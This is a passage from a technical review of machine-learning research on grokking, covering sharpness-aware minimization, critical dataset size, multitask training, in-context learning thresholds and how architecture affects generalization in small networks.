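A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks at flat minima generalize better, and many researchers have since looked for ways to reach such minima.

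Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to minimize the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them using the second gradient.

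Near a minimum with curvature k, moving a distance ρ raises the loss by kρ²/2. For ρ = 0.1, the increase is 0.5 at a sharp minimum with k = 100 and 0.005 at a flat one with k = 1. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) needs two gradients per step, so each step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary training step.

Harwani tested SAM on addition modulo 97 and 113 with one- and two-layer transformers, training on 30% of the pairs. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, across nine values of ρ and five random starts for each network and task. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 198 reached 99% accuracy on both training and held-out pairs.

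The runs with SAM alone nevertheless ended at the flattest minima. For the one-layer network on addition modulo 113, the curvature in the steepest direction averaged 0.000013 with SAM alone at ρ = 1.25, compared with 0.055 with weight decay alone. These SAM runs averaged 42% held-out accuracy, while the weight decay runs averaged 100%.

Much of that 42% may come from mirror pairs, where (a, b) is in the training data and (b, a) is held out. Harwani describes a split that counts the two orders as one pair, so a network that only memorizes should score near 1%. But networks with no regularizer scored 26% to 35%, about what mirror pairs would produce if the split had actually treated the two orders as separate.

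SAM sped up generalization when combined with weight decay. The next table compares weight decay alone with the best value of ρ for each network and task. The last column accounts for the second gradient SAM computes at each step, so a value below 1 means SAM needed more compute to generalize than weight decay alone.

| Network and task | Epochs, weight decay alone | Epochs, with SAM | Best ρ | Speedup in epochs | Speedup per gradient computed |
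|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, modulo 97 | 11,169 | 2,798 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| One layer, modulo 113 | 5,538 | 1,639 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Two layers, modulo 113 | 11,266 | 5,616 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Two layers, modulo 97 | 6,770 | 4,255 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Even these figures overstate SAM's benefit, because they use the best of nine settings with only five runs each. In the two-layer networks, SAM saved no computation. Harwani also found that SAM sped up training on image and text tasks, up to a certain ρ, but did not isolate the effect of weight decay in those tasks.

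Harwani attributes the speedup to flatness, but the final curvatures only partly support this. Adding SAM to weight decay led to far flatter minima in the two-layer networks. In the one-layer networks, however, where the speedup was greatest, the fastest setting ended at sharper minima than weight decay alone. For addition modulo 113, the curvature was 1.27 with SAM and weight decay together, compared with 0.055 with weight decay alone. The curvature could have been different earlier in training, when the networks switched solutions.

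The theoretical explanation also has a gap, because Harwani proves that in the hand-built networks where the rule has the smaller weight norm, the memorizing network and the rule network have the same total curvature at the same scale. The proof also shows that a memorizing network can be stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM, so SAM would push training away from it.

At the same scale, however, SAM destabilizes the rule network whenever it destabilizes the memorizing network. The memorizing network's total curvature is spread evenly over n directions, one for each training example. The rule network has the same total over at most n directions, so its largest curvature must be at least as high. With 10 inputs, 100 examples and r = 1, the largest curvature is 0.12 for the memorizing network and at least 1 for the two-input rule network. The theorem therefore shows how SAM could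 dislodge a network from a memorizing solution, but not why the network would then settle on the rule.

### Is flatness necessary?

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested the link between flatness and generalization by rewarding networks for being sharp. They used relative flatness, which combines the curvature at the last layer with the size of that layer's weights. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution. On modular arithmetic, relative flatness stayed high while a transformer memorized, then fell steeply near the point where the transformer generalized.

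They then subtracted a multiple of this measure from the loss, so that training favored high values. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way throughout reached about 60% validation accuracy, compared with 78% at best. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the figures were about 38% and 43%. When they removed the term partway through training, validation accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-10, the measure fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training.

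A second experiment serves as a partial control. Han and colleagues used the same method on CIFAR-10 to penalize neural collapse, in which the network's internal representations of all the examples in a class shrink toward a single point. Accuracy did not suffer, so the harm in the first experiment was not an inevitable result of adding a term to the loss.

Even so, "necessary" is too strong a conclusion. The sharp networks still generalized far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100. The extra term also interferes with ordinary learning, because it works only while the network's predictions are uncertain, and minimizing cross-entropy makes them more certain. Han and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and in places call flatness only "potentially necessary".

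The failure of SAM alone does not contradict them, because they hold that the network's internal features must also represent unseen data well. They also report that seeking flatter minima brings little improvement. Applying their own measure to Harwani's networks gives stronger evidence against them. On addition modulo 113, the measure averaged 48 for one-layer networks with no regularizer, which memorized, and about 2,070 for those with weight decay and SAM at ρ = 1, which generalized.

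Harwani points out that the measure also depends on confidence, which makes this comparison less decisive. If the correct logit is 10 above each of 112 equal incorrect logits, doubling the last layer's weights raises the gap to 20 without changing any answer, but relative flatness falls by a factor of about 5,500. Under cross-entropy, ordinary curvature also falls as confidence grows, so networks trained without weight decay may look flat whichever solution they have found.

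Softmax collapse, a numerical failure, may also have stopped learning in the 180 failed runs before flatness could make a difference, because SAM alone does not limit the logits as weight decay does. A fairer test would prevent the collapse and compare curvature at equal confidence, as Varma and colleagues compared weight norms.

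## How much data, and which examples

Changing the training examples can matter as much as adding a penalty or dropout. Memorizing each new example takes more of the network's capacity, while the rule needs no more than before, so adding data favors the rule even if the penalty stays the same. More data also excludes wrong rules that happen to fit a smaller dataset.

### The share of the table

Nanda and colleagues varied the amount of training data for modular addition in their one-layer transformers:

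| p | λ | Share of the table | Training pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 | 30% | 843 | Never generalized |
| 53 | 5 | 30% | 843 | Generalized late |
| 113 | 1 | 10% to 20% | 1,277 to 2,554 | No generalization within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 1 | 30% to 50% | 3,831 to 6,385 | Generalized late |
| 113 | 1 | 60% or more | 7,661 or more | Generalized at once |
| 401 | 1 | 5% to 10% | 8,040 to 16,080 | Never generalized |
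| 401 | 1 | 20% to 30% | 32,160 to 48,240 | Generalized at once |

For p = 113, the training loss fell below 0.000001 almost immediately at every data fraction, so the amount of data affected only performance on unseen pairs. In the runs that generalized, the test loss eventually fell below 0.000001 too, which would have been impossible for a network that had only memorized mirror pairs.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the p = 53 networks needed stronger weight decay because it is easy to memorize so few pairs. The p = 401 networks, which had far more pairs, generalized immediately even with weak decay. In runs of limited length, more data and stronger decay can each make up for a lack of the other.

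The number of pairs alone does not determine the outcome. 3,831 pairs were enough for p = 113, but 16,080 were too few for p = 401, possibly because a rule with more possible answers is harder to learn or needs more weight. Ootani found a similar pattern with a fixed set of possible inputs. With 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, all ten networks learned ab + cd modulo 8, but only four of ten learned it modulo 10. With 3,000 inputs, all ten succeeded on both tasks. The pattern has exceptions near the threshold. With 30% of the inputs for ab + c, no network succeeded modulo 5, while all ten did modulo 6.

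### A critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues used the critical dataset size, at which the general and memorizing circuits are equally efficient, to predict two effects that nobody had reported before.

"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" calls the first effect ungrokking. It should occur when a network that has learned the rule from the full table continues training on a subset below the critical size. Memorizing the subset takes smaller weights than the rule does, so weight decay should push the network back toward memorization. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill as it trains on new examples, but ungrokking requires only the removal of examples.

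Varma and colleagues confirmed the prediction on addition modulo 113. On small subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Final test accuracy dropped sharply below a subset size that was almost the same for every λ they tried, as the theory predicts. Many of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tested showed the same effect. These networks started with the rule, so they cannot have failed because the rule was slow to learn.

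The second effect, semi-grokking, is a late rise to only partial test accuracy. It can happen near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network may keep a mixture of both. The researchers trained 200 networks from random weights on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with clearly partial accuracy. Many others paused at partial accuracy before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, or 12% of the table, test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%.

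These long runs cast doubt on the lower limit on data in Nanda and colleagues' sweep. Their networks given 20% of the table trained on 2,554 pairs, more than any of these 200 runs used, but for only 40,000 epochs. They probably needed longer training rather than more data.

Too little training time could also reconcile the p = 53 result with the theory that λ does not change the critical size. If the rule already needed less weight than memorizing at λ = 1, stronger decay may only have made the network generalize sooner. More data and stronger decay could then substitute for each other in speeding up generalization, but only data would change which solution needs less weight. Starting a p = 53 network from the rule and continuing training at λ = 1 on the same 843 pairs would test this explanation.

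Finding the rule can take more data than keeping it, so the critical size is not a single number. Networks that started from the rule kept about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". On small datasets, networks that started from the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so ordinary training had missed a better solution.

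### When the network has room to memorize

In the runs with 30% to 50% of the table, the networks memorized every training pair before they generalized. Running out of room to memorize therefore can't be the general explanation for why more data might favor the rule.

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested the role of capacity more directly by changing the width of a one-layer transformer (the number of values it uses to represent each symbol). To measure capacity, they first assigned random answers to all 12,769 pairs for p = 113, giving mirror pairs the same answer. Wider networks could memorize more of these pairs.

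Wider networks needed less data to generalize. Networks of width 32 needed about 4,000 pairs to reach nearly perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, while networks of width 64 needed about 3,000. All the networks in this comparison, with widths from 32 to 64, fitted their training data perfectly within a few epochs, so they had enough capacity to memorize it. If generalization depended on exhausting that capacity, the wider networks would have needed more data.

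Wider networks may find the rule sooner, so the experiment does not show that the rule takes less weight in a wider network. The thresholds of 3,000 and 4,000 pairs could also fall with longer training. Either way, a network can generalize before it runs out of capacity.

Very small networks can lack the capacity to memorize all their training data, and then the objection does apply. A network of width 8 could not store all of its 3,000 training pairs. In some runs it memorized part of the data, then began to generalize, and its training and test accuracy rose together. Huang and colleagues call this progression. The weight norm typically rose during progression and fell during grokking. They attribute the rise to the network needing the rule to lower its training loss, and the fall to weight decay, which favors the solution with smaller weights after the network has fitted the data.

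These two routes to generalization can produce double descent, in which test performance improves, worsens and then improves again as networks grow. With a small enough dataset, the smallest networks partly generalize but cannot memorize everything, medium-sized ones memorize, and larger ones learn the rule.

### Generalizing from less data with a teacher

A teacher network can make up for some of the missing data. In Singh and colleagues' distillation experiments, the teacher first learned addition or subtraction modulo 113 from 35% of the table, about 4,470 pairs. New networks then learned the same operation modulo 107.

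The new networks learned to match the probabilities that the teacher produced after reading the two numbers and the operation, but before reading the modulus. The researchers hoped to transfer what the teacher had learned about addition or subtraction in general. But the two tasks overlap heavily. For addition, the answers are identical whenever the two numbers add up to less than 107, as about half of all pairs do.

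When trained with a teacher, the new networks needed only 20% of their table, about 2,290 pairs, to generalize. Networks trained on 20% without a teacher failed even after 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. Weight decay did improve generalization in networks that had a teacher.

Singh and colleagues describe this as generalization below the critical threshold, which they put at about 25% of the table. Varma and colleagues saw a network generalize from 12%, but in far longer runs. The teacher may therefore have helped the network find the rule much faster, without changing the amount of data at which the rule becomes more efficient than memorizing.

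Singh and colleagues also took a network that had learned the rule modulo 113 and trained it further on the table for modulo 107. With a teacher, it performed well on the new task using only 10% of the table, about 1,140 pairs, and remembered the old one. Without a teacher, it also learned the new task quickly but forgot the old one. This fits the ungrokking results, in which networks that had already learned the rule needed less data than networks that started from random weights.

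### Storing examples or storing features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) found a similar switch in networks that do no arithmetic. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, of which about ten were nonzero. In the simplest version, the network had to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it. Two numbers are too few to represent each feature separately, so the features have to share them, which is called superposition.

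The network compresses each input into two numbers, so every training example becomes a point on a plane. After training on a small dataset, these points formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, while the directions that represented individual features looked disordered. After training on a large dataset, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. It now stored features, which also occur in new inputs, instead of individual examples. As the dataset grew from small to large, the test loss rose before it fell, so adding data made the network worse over part of that range.

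The network began to store features instead of individual examples when the dataset reached about 5,000 examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear alongside the paper, replicated the experiment and found the same switch at about 20,000, and nobody could explain the difference. In his replication, the weight norm grew with the dataset while the network stored examples, then fell quickly once the network learned features. We would expect this pattern if memorizing more examples required larger weights.

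Jermyn also found that changing the strength of weight decay did not change how much data the switch required. This is evidence against the idea that the switch happens when the weight decay penalty for storing examples grows too large, since stronger decay should then trigger it with less data. When he varied how often features appeared, the switch came once the dataset contained each feature roughly ten times. The pattern was less clear in networks that compressed the input into more than two numbers.

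The first of these results is weak evidence against circuit efficiency, because that theory also predicts a threshold that does not depend on the strength of decay. The comparison with modular addition is loose. Even the networks that stored features represented only five of the 10,000 features well, so they had not learned a rule that is right on all unseen inputs. The networks' limited capacity may also have contributed to the switch.

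### Variety and repetition

Repeating an example makes a dataset larger without adding information about the rule. Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network then represented this example, instead of a feature, at one of the five corners of the pentagon. Two or three copies did not have this effect. Repetition can therefore make a network more likely to memorize an example, even when the rest of the dataset is large enough for the network to learn features.

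Nanda and colleagues compared fresh and repeated examples on the addition of five-digit numbers. There are 10 billion possible pairs, so when they drew new pairs at every step, the network almost never saw the same one twice and had almost nothing to gain from memorizing answers. Training and test loss fell together. When they trained on only 700 fixed examples, training loss fell first and the network generalized late. They found the same contrast between fresh examples and 512 fixed ones on two other tasks, repeating part of a sequence and picking out a particular symbol.

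### Choosing informative examples

Even among distinct examples, some reveal more about the rule than others. Notsawo and colleagues tested this on the task of filling in a low-rank matrix. They measured the coherence of each row and column, which is how strongly it aligns with the few patterns that make up the matrix. For row i of a matrix with n rows and rank r,

coherence of row i = (n / r) × (squared length of row i in the matrix of column patterns)

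where each column pattern has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The average over all rows is always 1. If every entry of a 10 × 10 matrix is the same, each row has coherence 1, and any entry is as informative as any other. If the matrix has a single nonzero entry, the row that contains it has coherence 10 and the other rows have 0. A random choice of 70 entries would miss the nonzero one 30% of the time, and no penalty could then recover it.

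The researchers chose a share τ of the known entries from those with the highest combined row and column coherence, and drew the rest at random. The number of entries needed to recover the matrix and the training time fell exponentially as τ approached 1. Careful selection can thus replace a large amount of data, but this method requires knowing the patterns of the complete matrix in advance, so the experiment does not show how to choose examples when the rule is unknown.

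Coherence had the opposite effect when the rule was a weighted sum with few nonzero weights. In that task, coherence measures how closely the training inputs line up with individual weights, and higher coherence increased both the number of examples needed and the delay. Suppose 5 of 100 weights are nonzero and each of 30 examples reveals a different weight, chosen at random. The chance that the examples reveal all five nonzero weights is about 0.2%. If each example instead mixes all the inputs, every answer carries some information about every nonzero weight. The best examples therefore depend on the structure of the rule, as does the best penalty.

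Ootani tested another way to use a fixed number of examples, on the task ab + cd modulo 10. A single network trained on 160 examples of the whole task, 1.6% of the possible inputs, failed in all ten runs. Ootani then trained two networks instead, one on 80 examples of multiplication and the other on 80 of addition, which covered 80% of the possible inputs for each operation. At λ = 0.1, the two networks together passed 70% accuracy on the whole task in all ten runs and averaged 89%.

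The divided training also supplied the intermediate answers, which could explain the improvement. To check this, Ootani trained a single network on 160 examples of the whole task to output both products and their sum. It still failed in all ten runs, so the intermediate answers were not enough without denser coverage of the inputs.

However, a system could exceed 70% accuracy without learning both rules. In one run, the combined system was 97% accurate when the final addition used a pair from the training set and 10% accurate when it did not. If 80% of the final additions used training pairs, its overall accuracy would be about 80%, which counts as a success. Dense coverage allowed some of the addition networks to learn the rule, but it also allowed a lookup table to pass the test.

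## Training on several tasks at once

When a network learns several tasks with the same weights, it can use part of its computation for all of them if the tasks share structure. To subtract modulo p, for example, it can place the numbers on the same circles that it uses for addition and take the difference of two angles instead of their sum. A network that memorizes can't reuse anything this way, and a second task roughly doubles the answers it has to store. Weight decay should therefore favor the algorithmic solution more strongly as the number of related tasks grows.

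Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the more tasks a network has to learn, the fewer internal representations are good enough for all of them, so networks that learn more tasks should end up more alike. They called this the multitask scaling hypothesis. Extra tasks rule out shortcuts that work for only one task, but a large enough network can still memorize by storing a lookup table for every task.

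Neither argument gives much reason to expect a benefit from combining unrelated tasks. Multiplication modulo p resembles addition but needs the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list, counted from zero. Since 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3, their product is the number at position 5, which is 5. A network can therefore use circles to multiply too, but circles built for addition have the numbers in the wrong order.

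### Arithmetic tasks in one network

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained some two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 together, and others on these two tasks plus x² + y². Each task had its own output layer, and the tasks shared all other weights. The models trained on half of the input pairs, and the loss was the sum of the task losses. The table shows when held-out accuracy on each task reached 90%, averaged over three runs and rounded.

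| λ | Two tasks: addition | Two tasks: multiplication | Three tasks: addition | Three tasks: multiplication | Three tasks: x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,100 | 21,100 | 15,300 | 18,400 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 16,200 | 26,300 | 25,000 | 25,800 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 28,300 | 54,500 | 53,900 | 54,600 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 45,100 | 82,200 | 78,500 | 81,800 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 98,800 | 179,900 | 177,900 | 181,400 |
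| 0 | never | never | never | never | never |

The runs without weight decay lasted between 50,000 and 250,000 steps. Softmax collapse may explain why they failed, since the loss was cross-entropy.

Xu reports that networks learn multiplication first, then x² + y², then addition. All three-task runs at λ = 1 followed this order, but across all values of λ only 6 of 15 did. Multiplication was first or tied for first in 14 of the 15. With two tasks, networks usually learned both within a few hundred steps of each other, and at λ = 0.1 they learned addition first on average.

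The order in which tasks are learned seems to depend on the mixture and the learner rather than on a fixed ranking of difficulty. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a transformer trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication together learned multiplication last. Addition and subtraction can share circular representations of numbers, which may have left multiplication competing with both. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes a kernel method, not a neural network, that learned addition before x² + y².

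Training on several tasks did not speed up any of them. In Xu's runs at λ = 1, single tasks generalized within 2,000 to 3,700 steps, compared with 9,700 to 16,100 for two tasks and 13,100 to 26,400 for three. The mixture in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* failed with 30% of the table, which was enough for a single task. Both mixtures included multiplication, however, so neither result shows what would happen with addition and subtraction alone. In the mixture, those two tasks came to use the same representation, whereas networks trained on each one separately found quite different solutions. This sharing did not make the whole mixture easier to learn.

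Xu also tested how well the trained networks tolerate changes to their weights. Blending 95% of the final weights with 5% of the starting weights reduced accuracy to about 1%, the same as guessing. Discarding the smaller half of the weight changes made during training had the same effect, even though the larger half accounted for 99.3% of the changes' total squared size.

Most of the weight change in a run lies along a few main directions. In another experiment, Xu removed a fraction of each gradient's component outside those directions. Removing 7% tripled the time to generalize with two tasks and more than doubled it with three. Removing 10% to 25% prevented generalization within the 50,000 or 60,000 steps allowed. Oddly, the two-task network did generalize when 50% was removed, at around step 37,000.

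These figures come from one run per setting. Two undisturbed three-task runs with the same random seed and λ learned addition at steps 30,500 and 25,600. The 27% delay after a 1% removal is not much larger than this difference between repeats. Xu also reports that similar interference delays or prevents generalization on single tasks, so the fragility may have little to do with the number of tasks.

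### Similar maps from different tasks

The tasks in Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, have more in common. The data described 5,075 real cities, which the network saw only as random ID numbers. Seven tasks asked for facts that depend on where the cities are:

- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the angle formed by three cities
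- the area of the triangle between three cities
- the perimeter of a shape with cities as its corners
- whether a city lies inside a shape formed by others
- whether two line segments between cities cross

The network never received the coordinates, but a map of the cities would help with every task.

Park compared the networks' representations of the cities using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two representations have the same geometry apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Networks trained on one task represented the cities very differently, sometimes even when they learned the same task from different starting weights. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers. The average covers only pairs of networks with no task in common, so a shared task can't explain the similarity.

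The single-task networks were also highly accurate, except for those trained on the crossing task, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. The result supports the multitask scaling hypothesis, although Park tested only one architecture.

Adding a second task had a larger effect on the crossing task, where it determined whether the network found a general solution at all within the training time allowed. A network trained on crossing alone never learned it, and the cities' coordinates could not be read from its internal activity. When Park paired crossing with any of the other six tasks, the network learned both. Park suggests that training on the second task builds a map that the network can then use to decide whether lines cross. Extra practice on crossing does not explain the result, because the paired networks had the same one million crossing examples and went through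 them half as often.

A network with a shared map may still represent new information outside it. Park further trained a network that had learned all seven tasks on 100 invented cities, using two tasks at a time. When one of the two was distance, the network generally did worse on the new cities than after training on the better task alone. It also represented the new cities outside the existing map. Networks trained only on distance had been the least similar to the others, but Park does not claim that this caused the problem.

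### When more tasks do not help

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks. One set of tasks involved whole numbers and included addition, greatest common divisors and digit sums. The other involved properties of permutations. The researchers used linear probes, simple models that predict an answer from a network's internal activity, to find out what the networks represented about tasks they had not been trained on.

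For whole numbers, the probes explained 20% of the variance with one training task and 37% with 16. For permutations, the share rose from 21% with one task to 31% with eight, then fell to 30% with 16. Probes on an untrained network already explained about 22% for permutations, so the gain there was modest. A simpler network without attention showed no comparable improvement on whole numbers.

A better probe score did not mean that the network could perform the new tasks. Networks trained on 16 permutation properties were right 17% of the time on unseen properties. Always giving the most common answer for each property would have scored 33%.

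How well networks learned a new task from a few examples depended heavily on whether they had trained on a closely related task. Meng and colleagues gave networks 20 examples of subtracting 1. Networks trained on eight tasks, including adding 1, reached 72% accuracy, while those trained on four tasks that did not include it reached less than 1%. When adding 1 was left out of the eight tasks, accuracy fell to 17%, even though each of the remaining seven received more training examples than before.

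Increasing the number of tasks from eight to 16 lowered accuracy on subtracting 1 from 72% to 21%, and accuracy on ordinary addition, which was a training task, from 86% to 35%. The total amount of training was fixed, so each task received half as many examples. Doubling the training of the 16-task networks raised their accuracy on subtracting 1 to 36%, so having fewer examples per task explains only part of the drop on subtracting 1. Meng and colleagues did not run the same control for addition.

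Training on related tasks did not reliably make networks more alike. Pairs of networks trained on mathematically related permutation properties had an average CKA of 0.14, compared with 0.09 for other pairs. But when each network learned four properties, the number of related properties across two networks had no consistent effect on their similarity. Park varied the number of tasks, not how closely they were related, so this result does not contradict Park's.

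### Task thresholds in in-context learning

A network learns in context when it works out a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Such a network can memorize whole tasks instead of individual answers. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using weighted sums of eight inputs. Each sequence contained up to 16 noisy examples of one weighted sum, and the network had to predict each answer from the examples before it. The training sequences all came from a fixed pool of tasks, each with its own eight weights for the sum.

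There are two good ways to do this. The memorizing method stores the pool of tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. The general method, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the examples and works for any task.

Suppose the pool contains only multiplication by 1 and by 4, and the examples come from a new task, multiplication by 2. With the noise level that Raventós and colleagues used, one example with input 1 and answer 2 leads the memorizing method to estimate a multiplier of 1.01, while ridge regression estimates 1.60. After ten such examples, the memorizing method estimates 1.00 and ridge regression estimates 1.95. Further examples increase the weight that the memorizing method gives to multiplication by 1, which is the wrong task.

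The trained networks resembled the memorizing method when the pool of tasks was small and ridge regression when it was large, with the change occurring between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the networks closer to memorizing when the pool was below this range and closer to ridge regression when it was above, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

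Stronger weight decay lowered this threshold but made the predictions worse. In small networks, extra layers or width raised it, as expected if spare capacity helps a network memorize. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), which analyzes a simplified transformer, likewise measures variety by the number of tasks per input dimension.

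*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar transition in modular arithmetic. Each of the 841 possible tasks was to compute ax + by modulo 29 with a different hidden pair of values for a and b. The researchers separately varied the number of training tasks and the share of input pairs used in training. A larger share of pairs helped networks answer new inputs on familiar tasks, but networks solved new tasks only after training on about 256 tasks or more.

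Some networks solved new tasks by combining the examples in their input. For instance, if (1, 2) gives 7 and (3, 1) gives 11, then their sum, (4, 3), must give 18, whatever a and b are. As accuracy on new tasks rose, accuracy on the training tasks fell. The threshold also depended on preparing the data carefully. He, Doshi and colleagues chose tasks in structured groups of four and gave every task equal space in each batch, because networks learned nothing from ordinary random batches.

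A six-layer network trained on 256 tasks learned to solve new tasks and later lost the ability. This is the reverse of grokking, since the general method comes first and further training can destroy it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the sequence as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Memorizing the training tasks fits the data better but is more complex, and fit matters more as training continues. They found that the time before memorizing takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

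A threshold measured in a run of limited length could just be the point where memorizing takes longer than the run. Raventós and colleagues checked for this by training small networks four times as long, and the threshold did not move.

Researchers disagree about what sets the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that it depends on which circuit learns faster, not on a lack of room to memorize. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both explanations. Their networks predicted sequences of symbols from a pool of random processes, and the outcome depended on two thresholds:

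- Below the lower threshold, the network memorized the pool before it could learn the full general method.
- Between the two, it learned the general method first and later switched to memorizing. Halving the distance to the upper threshold made the general method last about four times as long.
- Above the upper threshold, the network appeared to keep the general method indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues attribute this limit to the network's inability to store and retrieve so many processes reliably.

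### Task variety or more data?

Adding tasks usually changes the amount of data too, and the studies handled this in different ways:

| Study | Held fixed | Changed with the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | Share of input pairs used for training | Each task added another set of answers |
| Park | 42 million examples seen in total | Each task added 1 million distinct examples |
| Meng and colleagues | 1.28 million examples seen in total | Examples per task fell to 80,000 with 16 tasks |
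| Raventós and colleagues | 128 million sequences in the main comparison | Sequences per task fell |
| He, Doshi and colleagues | About 205 million sequences | Sequences per task fell |

Park attributes the similar maps to task variety and not just to the quantity of data, but the three-task networks saw three times as many distinct examples as the single-task ones. Training a single-task network on three million distinct examples would test that claim. Meng and colleagues' design has the opposite weakness, because less training on each task could hide a benefit from variety.

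Raventós and colleagues provide the best control because they also varied the number of sequences while keeping the tasks the same. Below the threshold, more data alone made the networks worse at new tasks, so the improvement from adding tasks can't be due to the amount of data.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also held the total number of prompts fixed, at 1.2 million, while raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192. Prompts per task fell from 50,000 to 6,250, yet the gap in performance between trained and new tasks narrowed. A learner that could adapt its features narrowed the gap mainly by improving on new tasks. A kernel learner also improved on new tasks, but it got worse at the ones it had trained on.

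## What architecture changes

A network's architecture includes how many layers it has, whether it uses attention, and which activation function its neurons apply. Architecture can affect whether a network reaches a general solution, how soon it does, and which general solution it reaches. Accuracy on unseen inputs is enough to study whether and when a network generalizes, but identifying which solution it reached requires looking inside the network.

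### Depth and activation functions

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, or 1,882 pairs. Most were multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention. They compared the activation functions ReLU, GELU (a smooth version of ReLU) and tanh (which maps every value to between −1 and 1). Each row of the results table covers five runs of up to 400,000 steps of gradient descent with momentum.

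| Layers | Width | Activation | λ | Learning rate | Runs that generalized | Mean delay in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | GELU | 0.002 | 0.01 | 4 of 5 | 72,000 |
| 4 | 256 | GELU | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 4 | 256 | ReLU | 0.002 | 0.01 | 2 of 5 | 266,000 |
| 4 | 256 | Tanh | 0.002 | 0.01 | 3 of 5 | 243,000 |
| 4 | 512 | GELU | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| 4 | 512 | ReLU | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 196,800 |
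| 4 | 512 | Tanh | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 2 of 5 | 188,000 |
| 8, with skip connections | 512 | GELU | 0.002 | 0.01 | 3 of 5 | 33,300 |

In Manir and Rupa's experiments, plain four-layer GELU networks failed at λ = 0.002 but succeeded in all five runs when they were wider and had weaker decay and a higher learning rate. With the other two activation functions, some four-layer networks generalized even at the original setting. These successes undercut the conclusion Manir and Rupa draw from the failed GELU runs, that plain four-layer networks fail and deeper networks need stabilizing parts.

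The failed networks never reached 99% accuracy on their training data, so they were not stuck in a memorizing solution. The most likely cause is excessive weight decay. In a separate sweep with the wider GELU network and the higher learning rate, all three runs generalized at λ = 0.001, but none fitted the training data within 60,000 steps at λ = 0.002. Greater width and a higher learning rate were therefore not enough to fix the four-layer network's failure to fit its training data.

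Depth probably still matters, because the two-layer networks fitted the data within 2,000 steps at λ = 0.002. Each layer multiplies the signal by its weights, so small weights weaken the output more in a deeper network, which may therefore tolerate less weight decay. The eight-layer networks counteracted this with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the signal. They were also wider than the failed networks, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

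The same reasoning could explain the order of the activation functions at λ = 0.002. For inputs near zero, GELU outputs about half its input, so four layers shrink a weak signal about sixteenfold, while tanh leaves it almost unchanged.

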